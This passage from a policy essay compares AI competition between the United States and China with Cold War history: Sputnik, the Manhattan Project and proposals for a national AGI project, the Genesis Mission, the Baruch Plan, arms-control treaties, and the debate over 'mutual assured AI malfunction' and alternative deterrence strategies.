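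Sputnik gives much less support to the claim that a shock shows how far ahead a rival is. It revealed a real Soviet advantage in heavy rockets, and Quarles was right to revise his opinion of Soviet engineers. But the Soviet Union reached orbit first partly because Eisenhower had chosen a rocket that took longer to develop, and its lead in launching satellites did not extend to missiles ready for war. The alarm also made estimates of Soviet strength less accurate. Stoertz listed Sputnik among the influences that pushed analysts towards their inflated forecasts.

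The fall in share prices after R1 is no better a measure, because it reflected how far investors had misjudged the cost of building a good model and the strength of Chinese competition. If they had expected something different, the same model would have produced a different fall. People could reasonably conclude from R1 that the American lead was smaller than they had thought, but not how much smaller.

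AI analysts have one advantage over the missile analysts of 1957. Anyone with suitable computers could download R1 and test it, while American analysts could only watch Soviet missiles from a distance. Open release makes it much harder for a company to bluff about what a model can do, but it does not reveal how many chips China has, how well its factories can make new ones, what a model really cost, or what its laboratories are keeping to themselves. Roberts notes that restrictions on reporting have made Chinese progress in chips harder to follow. Analysts estimating China's strength in AI could follow Kent's draft note of 1961, which separated the performance of Soviet missiles, for which there was good evidence, from guesses about how many there were.

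## The Manhattan Project as a model for building AGI

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It was a crash programme, unlike the strategic review that produced NSC-68. Analysts cite it for AI because it is the best-known case of a state that feared a breakthrough and tried to achieve it first. Since 2024, a former AI researcher has predicted a similar programme for AGI, and a congressional commission has recommended one. In November 2025, President Trump launched a science programme that he compared to the Manhattan Project.

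### From Einstein's letter to the army

In 1939 Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the previous winter, and Szilard feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which did little at first. Enrico Fermi, whose work on chain reactions was central to building a bomb, waited months for $6,000 in funding. In 1941 the British concluded that a bomb could be built, but the American committee ignored their report for months. The full-scale effort began only that December.

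Szilard thought the government's slowness had delayed the Manhattan Project by at least a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recounts this slow start in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, because he expects Washington to be just as late with AI.

The army took over the project in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. He funded several methods of making the explosive material in parallel, since nobody knew which would work. About 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* likens its plant, payroll and workforce to those of the American car industry. Because turnover was high, some estimates of the total number who ever worked on it exceed 600,000, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* Most of them did not know what they were making. Bill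 Wilcox, who worked at the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, asked about the work at his job interview and learned only that it was secret. The public found out on 6 August 1945, when Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

The project cost about $2 billion at the time. The Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* puts this at $30 billion to $50 billion in today's money and notes that the B-29 bomber cost more, about $3 billion. In its peak year the project took 1 per cent of federal spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. That was a lot for one weapon, but a country fighting a world war could easily afford it.

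### How far behind Germany was

In June 1942, as the American effort was getting under way, Hitler decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), his armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the materials and workers for other weapons.

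The Allies did not know this. According to the Department of Energy's official history, their fears lasted until 1944, when an intelligence mission called ALSOS investigated the German programme and found that it had made little progress towards a weapon.

The original fear was still reasonable. Germany had excellent physicists, and underestimating them would have been disastrous for the Allies if Germany had built a bomb. It is harder to argue that the race explains everything the project did. Work continued after ALSOS found evidence that Germany was not close to a bomb, and after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. By July the project had also acquired a new purpose, which was to use the bomb against Japan. That month Szilard and about seventy colleagues petitioned for the United States to do so only if Japan had first refused to surrender.

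Americans overestimated Germany's atomic bomb programme in 1942 and the Soviet Union's missile programme during the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, though the first error led them to build a working bomb. Anyone proposing a crash programme for AGI should therefore say what news about China would make them slow or stop it.

### From forecast to recommendation

Aschenbrenner expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He said this would happen whether people liked it or not, though he also thought it was the only sane course. In his account, something first frightens officials, such as an AI system helping a novice make a biological weapon or the discovery that Chinese spies have got into the leading labs. The government then acts suddenly, as it did in March 2020, when within weeks it went from playing down Covid to spending more than 10 per cent of GDP. The AI companies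 merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

He did not think the army would necessarily employ those researchers. The companies might instead deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with it. The leading developers were still separate private companies in late 2026, but the deadline for his prediction is 2028.

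In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body created by Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The commissioners approved their annual report unanimously, according to Cleveland (2024) in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*.

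The commission suggested letting the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so that they could build expecting steady federal money. It also suggested giving a "DX Rating" to the items AI developers need. This is the highest priority in a system that lets the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue, so a maker of chips or electrical equipment would have to fill the project's orders before those of ordinary customers.

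Both measures are ways of buying from private companies, so the commission's programme would look less like Los Alamos than its name suggests. The recommendation sets no budget or deadline and does not mention safety. It also defines AGI as a system that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which most people would call superintelligence and which is much harder to reach than AGI in the usual sense.

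SCSP's memo of January 2025 covers organisation in more detail. SCSP proposes several "moonshots" at once because, it argues, AGI depends less purely on hardware than the space race did. This is one of the better parallels with the Manhattan Project, because Groves also backed several methods when he could not tell which would succeed. One project would be a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, run by a general, like Operation Warp Speed, the Covid vaccine programme of 2020. A six-month steering committee would follow the model of the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, whose scientists advanced both radar and the bomb. SCSP also wants a national bank to lend money for AGI infrastructure. It leaves others to clarify the respective roles of government and companies, which it calls "the nationalization issue".

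SCSP's own evidence only partly supports a government AGI programme. It reported that American models led and that American private investment in AI in 2023 was almost nine times China's. It worried that China had at least two institutes openly pursuing AGI and generated about twice as much electricity as the United States. A shortage of electricity is a good reason to build power stations, but it does not show that officials should direct the research.

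### What the Genesis Mission pays for

Trump's order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Officials also compared its scale to the Apollo moon programme (McKenzie, 2025). Gibbons notes that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had already called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

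The programme itself is about using AI for science. The Department of Energy is to link its supercomputers with the government's scientific data so that researchers can train specialised models and have AI agents test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. The order names fields such as nuclear fusion, critical materials and semiconductors, but does not use the term AGI. By October 2026 officials were calling the work "Super Intelligence (SI) for science" (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026), but the projects were still scientific.

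In one Genesis Mission project, Idaho National Laboratory and its partners will apply AI to designing, licensing and running nuclear plants. In another, Brookhaven National Laboratory will lead work on a model meant to simulate up to a billion electricity-grid scenarios in a day. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) counts 297 projects at 369 institutions after one year. A $293 million call for proposals drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. In October the department awarded $159 million to larger, second-phase projects and $96 million to early-career researchers (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). The mission's stated aim is to double the productivity of American science within ten years, which it might achieve without giving the United States an AGI of its own.

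Funding for the Genesis Mission is also on a different scale. Trump's order makes its plans subject to appropriations in seven places. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that both chambers of Congress refused the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft in November 2026 offered about $467.8 million for Genesis work. The Manhattan Project cost $22 billion over five years in 2008 dollars, so the draft would provide about a tenth of its average annual budget, and less after adjusting for inflation since 2008. Other federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to their models.

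Groves never had to make his case in public, but Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, told Wilkinson that a lack of funding was limiting its impact and that nothing mattered more to him than Congress. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil also rejects reports that his office is taking money from other research.

An opinion article in the South China Morning Post argues that Washington owned the Manhattan Project but is only a "tenant" in Genesis, because it depends on technology companies. This is too harsh on a programme built around the government's own laboratories and data, though it would be a fair description of federal access to the most capable models. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* calls Genesis industrial policy with national security branding and complains that talk of a new Manhattan Project makes anyone with questions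 seem naive. Congress has cut the budget despite this rhetoric.

### Theft, scale and the chain of command

The best argument for a real state project is that it could better protect AI models from theft. The core of a trained model is a file of numbers, and a spy who copies it has most of what the developer spent billions to make. Theft also makes the developer's safety precautions less useful, because the thief can ignore them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American labs. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could keep out a major state that made stealing a model its top priority. He wants vetted and monitored researchers, secure buildings, and government protection for the data centres.

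The Manhattan Project's security failed, which weakens the case that a government could keep an AGI project secure. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. But Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and produce the plutonium, and their first test came four years after the American one. Someone with a stolen AI model would need only enough chips to run it, so security matters more for AI than it did for the bomb.

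Scale is a weaker argument for a government project than it first appears, because private investors are already spending more than the bomb cost. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* compares the $100 billion to $500 billion promised for the Stargate data centres with about $30 billion for the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner imagines Congress spending trillions on chips and power. The government could still pool chips that are now divided among competitors. It could also supply land and speed up permits, which is why SCSP favours a military base as the site.

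The third argument is public accountability. Aschenbrenner thinks it reckless to let a chief executive command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, when laws, courts and elected governments have restrained armies for centuries. He adds that the AI companies' special governance arrangements collapsed at their first test, presumably meaning the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. A single project could also delay more easily. A company that stops to check a worrying safety result may lose ground to a competitor, but a project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to make the check. Aschenbrenner pictures officials deciding whether to postpone a training run for three months just as they learn that China has stolen their model, and he admits he is not confident they would handle it well.

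The wartime project is a bad model of accountability. Aschenbrenner himself points out that Congress and even the vice-president did not know about it, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the leaders of an AI version. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes four priorities and seven safety features for a scenario in which the government takes direct control. Such rules would have to exist before the project began, because a crash programme leaves little time to add them.

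### What Gibbons says about command

Gibbons thinks analysts have neglected three parts of the nuclear comparison: who commands the technology, how safety works in each field, and the Manhattan Project framing. According to her article's subtitle, nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, but she finds the comparison useful for showing the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility.

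An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. Members of Congress have proposed limits on using nuclear weapons first, most Americans tell pollsters they are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. This complicates Aschenbrenner's case, because moving decisions about AI from a company's head to the president would bring in elections and the courts but might still leave one person deciding.

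Gibbons also describes how the harm from AI would differ from that of a nuclear weapon, which kills people when a leader orders its use. A company that releases an AI model gives it to millions of users, and the damage comes later, when some of them use it for cyber-attacks or to develop biological weapons. Groves could make the bomb safer from misuse by guarding it. A state AGI project could do the same only by keeping its model from the public, which would sacrifice most of the benefits of AI because they come from people using it. Gibbons wants the government to have space and time to deal with these threats, and a race would leave it with less of both.

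### Apollo as the rival model

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) recommend the Apollo programme as a model instead. Matt Chessen works at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that AGI will be a general-purpose technology, useful in countless fields, so the country that uses it most widely will gain more than the one that invents it. In their view, a secret military project would make the public suspicious, and people don't adopt technology they distrust. They give the example of nuclear power, which they say has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but grew slowly because people associated it with the bomb.

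Their programme would teach people to use AI and set up advice offices for small businesses, like those that help American farmers. It would also fund safety research and technical approaches that companies neglect, and expand the electricity supply. They worry that a narrower race to build data centres and power stations would favour China, which planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035.

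One estimate puts the Manhattan Project and Apollo each at about 0.4 per cent of GDP a year, which would be $100 billion today. That is closer to their peak spending than to a typical year. Apollo was a much larger commitment than the Manhattan Project. According to the Congressional Research Service, it cost $98 billion in 2008 dollars over 14 years and took 2.2 per cent of federal spending at its peak.

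Apollo is an odd precedent for what they want. It was public and civilian, but its goal was as narrow as the Manhattan Project's, and it was openly a race with the Soviet Union. The scholarships and new technologies were by-products of going to the moon. Their proposals look more like the student loans and research grants that followed Sputnik. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from the Manhattan Project itself, arguing that the real lessons were about talent and steady research funding, and that China is the country applying them.

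Chessen and Martell disagree with Aschenbrenner about how long a lead in AI lasts and how much it matters. Having AI in every school and hospital would be little protection if the first superintelligence could disable other countries' weapons, but wide use matters more if rivals catch up within months. So far the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the American ones, which favours Chessen and Martell's view. Aschenbrenner argues that AI will soon speed up its own development, so that even a lead of months could be decisive. That question is still unsettled, and it would be rash to choose either programme as if the answer were known.

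### Why a rival might not wait

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They opposed a Manhattan-style push for superhuman AI, as TechCrunch reported in *Eric Schmidt argues against a Manhattan Project for AGI*. They argued that China would respond if the United States openly tried to gain permanent superiority. If Beijing believed the attempt might work, it would have every reason to sabotage it first, perhaps by cyber-attack. They called the stand-off that could result "mutual assured AI malfunction".

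In a memo two months earlier, Schmidt's own SCSP had called for "Manhattan-styled" programmes. It also recommended that the National Security Council prepare ways to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that rivals turn against the United States. If Americans want such options, they should expect Chinese planners to want them too.

AI Frontiers calls the problem the Manhattan Trap. It says people want to race because superintelligence could upend the military balance. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which the dominance the United States had after the Soviet collapse becomes permanent. But the more plausible that outcome looks, the more a rival stands to lose by waiting.

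The Manhattan Project largely escaped this danger. Germany did not know about the work in Tennessee and could not have bombed it. The Soviet Union knew through its spies, but it was an American ally. An AGI project would be harder to hide, because it would need public money from Congress and data centres that satellites can photograph. But American companies have said for years that they are trying to build AGI, and Beijing has tolerated this. The argument therefore depends on a government programme looking much more threatening than the companies do, which seems likely if its declared purpose is to win a race.

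### One bomb and an open-ended technology

The table compares the wartime project with American work on AGI as it stood in late 2026.

| | Manhattan Project | American work on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One kind of weapon, for use in one war | AI that can do most cognitive work, for many uses |
| Owner | The federal government, with private contractors | Competing private companies |
| Cost | $2 billion then, $30–50 billion today | $100–500 billion promised for Stargate alone |
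| Secrecy | Hidden from the public and most of its 130,000 workers | Companies sell their models but guard their methods |
| Finish line | A nuclear explosion, achieved in July 1945 | No agreed test |

Ownership may be the hardest of these to change. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thinks it is too late for governments to monopolise AI, because the main researchers, investments and intellectual property are already in private hands. Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, rejects the Manhattan comparison because greed, risky debt and financial engineering drive the current race. He also repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market. A government that took over AGI development might be unable to slow down without hurting millions of investors, so it could lose some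 of the freedom to pause that Aschenbrenner hopes to gain.

Every version of the proposal suffers from the lack of a clear endpoint. Groves's scientists knew they had succeeded when the test device exploded in the New Mexico desert. The commission wants the country to "acquire" a system that is better than the best human minds at everything, and a crash programme with that goal might run for decades. SCSP treats AGI as a series of levels and expected the next one during 2025, so officials using its definition could announce success whenever it suited them.

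A crash programme works best with a goal that people can tell they have reached. One such goal would be to secure a data centre well enough that a skilled team of government hackers cannot copy a model from it. Aschenbrenner mentions a "security crash program" as one of the first jobs for his larger project. This security work could go ahead without the rest of the project, and it would be useful whether AGI turns out to be a decisive weapon or a technology like electricity.

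## From atomic monopoly to arms control

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. In 1946 it offered to hand them to an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. In 1963 the two countries first agreed to limit nuclear tests, and in 1991 they signed their first treaty to cut their long-range arsenals. Analysts now use this history to argue for talks with China about AI, for deterring any sudden bid for superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), and for getting through the race safely without trying to win it.

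### The plan Baruch took to the United Nations

After Hiroshima, Truman's advisers did not know how to fit the bomb into the post-war world. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted to share control of it with Britain and the Soviet Union so the three powers could stop it spreading. According to *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023), Truman gave the question to a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. The committee relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. Robert Oppenheimer was the board's leading scientist.

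The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 started from a problem with inspection. The same plants can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors would have to guess what each government intended. The report proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself, leaving governments only the work that could not lead quickly to a bomb. A country running its own enrichment plant would then be in violation, whatever its government intended. The United States would in time share its knowledge and give up its weapons.

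Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan at the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, and only then discuss controls. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

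The veto and the order of steps gave Gromyko good grounds for refusing, but better terms would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945. Under Baruch's terms he would have had to stop while the Americans still had their bombs, and Truman would not disarm first in exchange for a Soviet promise. Kissinger and Allison conclude from this and similar episodes that no great power has ever given up a new technology that it feared a competitor might use against it. Britain and France built their own bombs even though the United States had promised to protect them.

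### From Cuba to the treaties

Eisenhower relied on the threat of all-out nuclear retaliation, which became harder to believe as Soviet forces grew. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, credits Kissinger's 1957 book *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* with a clear account of the problem. The American answer was "flexible response", which called for smaller nuclear weapons and stronger conventional forces to give a president choices between surrender and total war. Kennedy's administration took it up in 1961, and NATO formally adopted it in 1967. The change made American threats more credible but required more kinds of weapons.

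In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. American intelligence estimated that even after a successful American first strike, Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans. After thirteen days Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, and the two governments became more willing to make agreements. In June 1963 they set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections it would take to tell a small explosion from an earthquake.

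| Year | Agreement | Years after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty ends American and Soviet tests above ground | 18 |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty commits most countries to do without the bomb | 23 |
| 1972 | First strategic arms agreement (SALT I) caps missile launchers; Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limits defences | 27 |
| 1979 | SALT II sets further caps, though the US Senate never ratifies it | 34 |
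| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty abolishes a class of missiles | 42 |
| 1991 | START cuts long-range arsenals | 46 |
| 2010 | New START cuts them again | 65 |

The early agreements covered what each side could observe from outside. SALT I capped launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarine yards. It did not cap warheads, so both countries put several on each missile. The two arsenals peaked in the 1980s at more than 60,000 weapons, about twenty years after the superpowers began signing arms agreements.

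The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated in ways that needed no treaty. They agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance. American experts told their Soviet counterparts about permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right code. This help made the United States safer too, because a stolen Soviet bomb, or one used without authorisation, could have hit an American city.

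Many of the agreements have since expired or collapsed. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish research institute FIIA, still finds lessons for AI in the Cold War treaties, but notes that the United States left the intermediate-range treaty in 2019 and that Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023. New START expired in February 2026. As a model, these treaties offer an example of restraint that took decades to achieve and lasted only while both sides wanted it.

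### Talking before the arsenals exist

In their October 2023 article, Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argued that Washington and Moscow had found "islands of shared interests" even while each was trying to win. Both wanted to keep the bomb from other states and from terrorists at home, and to avoid a war that neither would survive. By the late 1960s each could destroy the other even after being attacked, a condition known as mutual assured destruction (MAD). Kissinger and Allison saw similar shared interests between the United States and China, which they called the only two AI superpowers.

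Kissinger and Allison rejected several proposals for AI as repeats of failed nuclear ideas. These included Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI, and Gary Marcus's proposal for a global governing body. Each would require leading states to put their sovereignty second, as the Baruch Plan had. Kissinger and Allison also wanted an international agency, comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but their plan differs mainly in the order of steps. It would start with a private conversation between the American and Chinese presidents, followed by an advisory group of scientists from both countries, then formal negotiations among countries with advanced AI, and only then an agency.

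The differences they themselves list are a serious problem for this plan. Companies lead AI development, software is much harder to observe than warheads, and the technology moves too fast for long negotiations. Nuclear arms control took decades, but they wanted restraints in place before governments built AI into their security systems. The nuclear record contains no example of two rivals adopting restraints so early. Allison (2024) again advised policymakers to "consult history" and pointed them back to the same article.

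*AI, arms control and the new cold war*, a reply in Australia's The Strategist, objected that Washington could hardly persuade Beijing to help build a system of non-proliferation while its export controls of October 2022 kept advanced chips from China in particular. Cold War history partly answers this objection, since the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from about 1950 and kept doing so through all the arms control treaties from 1963 to 1991. But those restrictions did not threaten the Soviet nuclear arsenal, which Moscow could build on its own. China's AI companies depend on foreign chips, so Beijing could reasonably suspect that an agreement would make their disadvantage permanent.

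### Ferguson's second atomic monopoly

Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, wrote his paper in June 2026, after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software. He compared the period after Mythos was revealed to the years from 1945 to 1949, though he admitted the analogy was imperfect. He thought that the United States again had a weapon its rival lacked, and that the rival had reason to fear an attack before it caught up.

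Ferguson thinks Xi Jinping might respond by moving against Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China could do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leaving the United States to decide whether to resist. To avoid such a crisis, Ferguson wants a new détente, like the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s. Its core would be an agreement, similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading to other countries. He also wants American companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

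The comparison with the atomic monopoly exaggerates how long the AI lead will last. The monopoly lasted four years, but Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to eighteen months, and Ferguson notes that OpenAI may already have done so. A lead that short gives Washington less to bargain with and Beijing less reason to risk a war over it.

The Soviet response to the Baruch Plan is evidence against Ferguson's argument that China should want limits now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. Ferguson himself explains that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its arsenal until it had caught up. Stalin was behind and vulnerable in 1946, and he chose to build nuclear weapons. Ferguson could answer that Truman's restraint made building them safe for Stalin, and that Xi can't count on the same restraint from Trump. That is possible, but Xi would then also have reason to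 distrust anything Trump signed.

Little evidence suggests that Chinese leaders share the fear Ferguson attributes to them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, writes that most reports on official thinking in Beijing describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. These reports could be wrong or out of date, but they suggest that the danger of a Chinese attack over Mythos was lower than Ferguson thought.

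### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue against a Manhattan-style push for AGI using the idea of "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), an AI version of MAD. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading powers. Their reasoning has four steps.

1. A state learns that a rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it could dominate everyone else. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger. The state has reason to fear either outcome.
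2. Waiting is therefore unsafe, and the state would rather stop the project before it succeeds.
3. The state has ways to do this, from hacking that spoils a training run to physical attacks on data centres.
4. The rival knows all this and expects its bid to fail, so it does not make one.

The threat of sabotage works only while AI projects remain easy to damage. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore cite as a precedent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. A country that could shield itself might have been tempted to strike first. Similarly, a country whose data centres were safe from sabotage might be tempted to race for superintelligence.

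Mazarr replies that this reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first without facing retaliation from the other's surviving weapons. MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first, and it gives them no clear moment to do so. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small, uneven steps, so each government would have to judge from doubtful intelligence whether a rival had gone too far. The side that got ahead would have a reason to hurry, since success would protect it from sabotage.

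Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. This criticism is less convincing, because a saboteur might only need to ruin the one training run that mattered. But an attack that small would delay the victim by perhaps a few months and leave it angrier and better protected.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives some formal support to the worry. It first models the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. In a single round, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is that both countries sabotage each other. This result supports the second and third steps of the MAIM argument but casts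 doubt on the fourth, since the threat leads to the sabotage it was supposed to prevent. However, governments deal with each other repeatedly, and players in repeated games can learn to hold back for fear of how the other will respond. The paper also models repeated play and pre-emptive strikes.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that superintelligence would let a country dominate a nuclear power at all. His paper appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. To disarm a nuclear rival, a country would have to find and destroy every weapon at once, with no chance to rehearse. The rival could move its launchers at random, use decoys, cut its control systems off from outside networks, or smuggle bombs in by sea. IAPS's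 *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the same difficulty among the reasons a decisive advantage is unlikely.

If Fearon is right, the first step of the MAIM argument is much weaker, because a rival's superintelligence would not by itself threaten a nuclear state's survival. In another paper in the collection, RAND analyst Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected a rival to disarm it might still attack. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, although he admits that companies seeking investors have every reason to exaggerate.

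### Riding out the race

Mueller and his colleague David Frelinger have since proposed AGI Rideout, a strategy of avoiding disaster on the way to AGI without trying to win the race or slow it. They think an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to develop ways of countering new weapons that AI may give its rivals, so that it keeps its options open whoever reaches AGI first.

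They say they took the idea from the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. The best known of these was the secure second strike. From the 1960s the United States kept its weapons on submarines and bombers and in underground silos, so that no surprise attack could destroy them all. That made it less urgent for either side to fire first in a crisis.

Mueller's paper in Kreps and colleagues describes the measures in more detail. A government can harden, hide or duplicate its data centres and get better at identifying who is behind a cyber-attack. Unlike building more missiles, most of these steps do not threaten anyone else. However, they cost money and reduce efficiency, and private companies will resist them unless they believe the danger is real. Mazarr proposes a similar scheme, in which the United States would also formally promise not to attack China's AI projects and would prepare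 hospitals, power companies and other services to keep working during AI-enabled attacks.

Rideout and MAIM both appeal to the Cold War but give opposite advice about data centres. MAD required each side's cities to be vulnerable, so that it had something to lose, and its weapons to be safe, so that it could always retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues treat data centres like the cities, which the superpowers agreed to leave largely undefended, while Frelinger and Mueller treat them more like the submarines that kept weapons safe. The nuclear precedent doesn't settle which view is right, because data centres are both something a country values and a source of its power, and no single kind of Cold War target was both.

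Rideout seems the safer choice, because it does less harm if its assumptions are wrong. If China never planned to attack, the United States will have paid for some unnecessary protection, whereas if MAIM's assumptions are wrong, two nuclear powers will have prepared attacks on each other's territory to prevent something that was not about to happen. Rideout does little about the other fear behind MAIM, that a country might lose control of its own AI system, and better-protected data centres could make such a system harder for anyone to stop.

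### Close calls and the need for luck

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) take a gloomier view of the same years. In *AI and International Security*, they suggest that the closest parallel to the present may be the start of the Cold War, when a range of new technologies forced governments to rethink their security. That rethinking took decades, new academic disciplines, and close work between politicians and technical experts, and even then there were "harrowing close calls and a great degree of luck".

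On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small warning charges around a Soviet submarine that was carrying a nuclear torpedo. By later accounts, its captain thought war might have begun and wanted to fire, but another senior officer talked him out of it. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew this was happening. Moments like this are missing from a list of treaties, and from arguments that deterrence must work because there has been no nuclear war.

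Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior security officials and found that none felt able to predict how AI would change international security. They also explain why the methods that kept the nuclear peace might not last. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030, then by 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. If submarines became easy to find, the most secure part of the second-strike force would be in doubt. Fearon would reply that there are other ways to hide weapons and that detection has physical limits. He may be right, but governments would have to adopt new ways of hiding weapons faster than they have ever replaced a submarine fleet.

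OpenAI sells the technology it is describing, and more technical input from AI companies, which the paper calls for, would increase OpenAI's influence. The historical claim doesn't depend on that interest, since strategists in the 1950s did need physicists to tell them what a bomb could do.

### What an inspector could count

Most objections to the nuclear comparison concern verification. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military versions look alike and both armed forces and businesses use it widely. The similarity makes cheating easy to hide, and the wide use means that an inspector who looks closely enough to detect cheating will also learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one who examines a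 leading AI model may need to see its code, its training data and how the armed forces use it.

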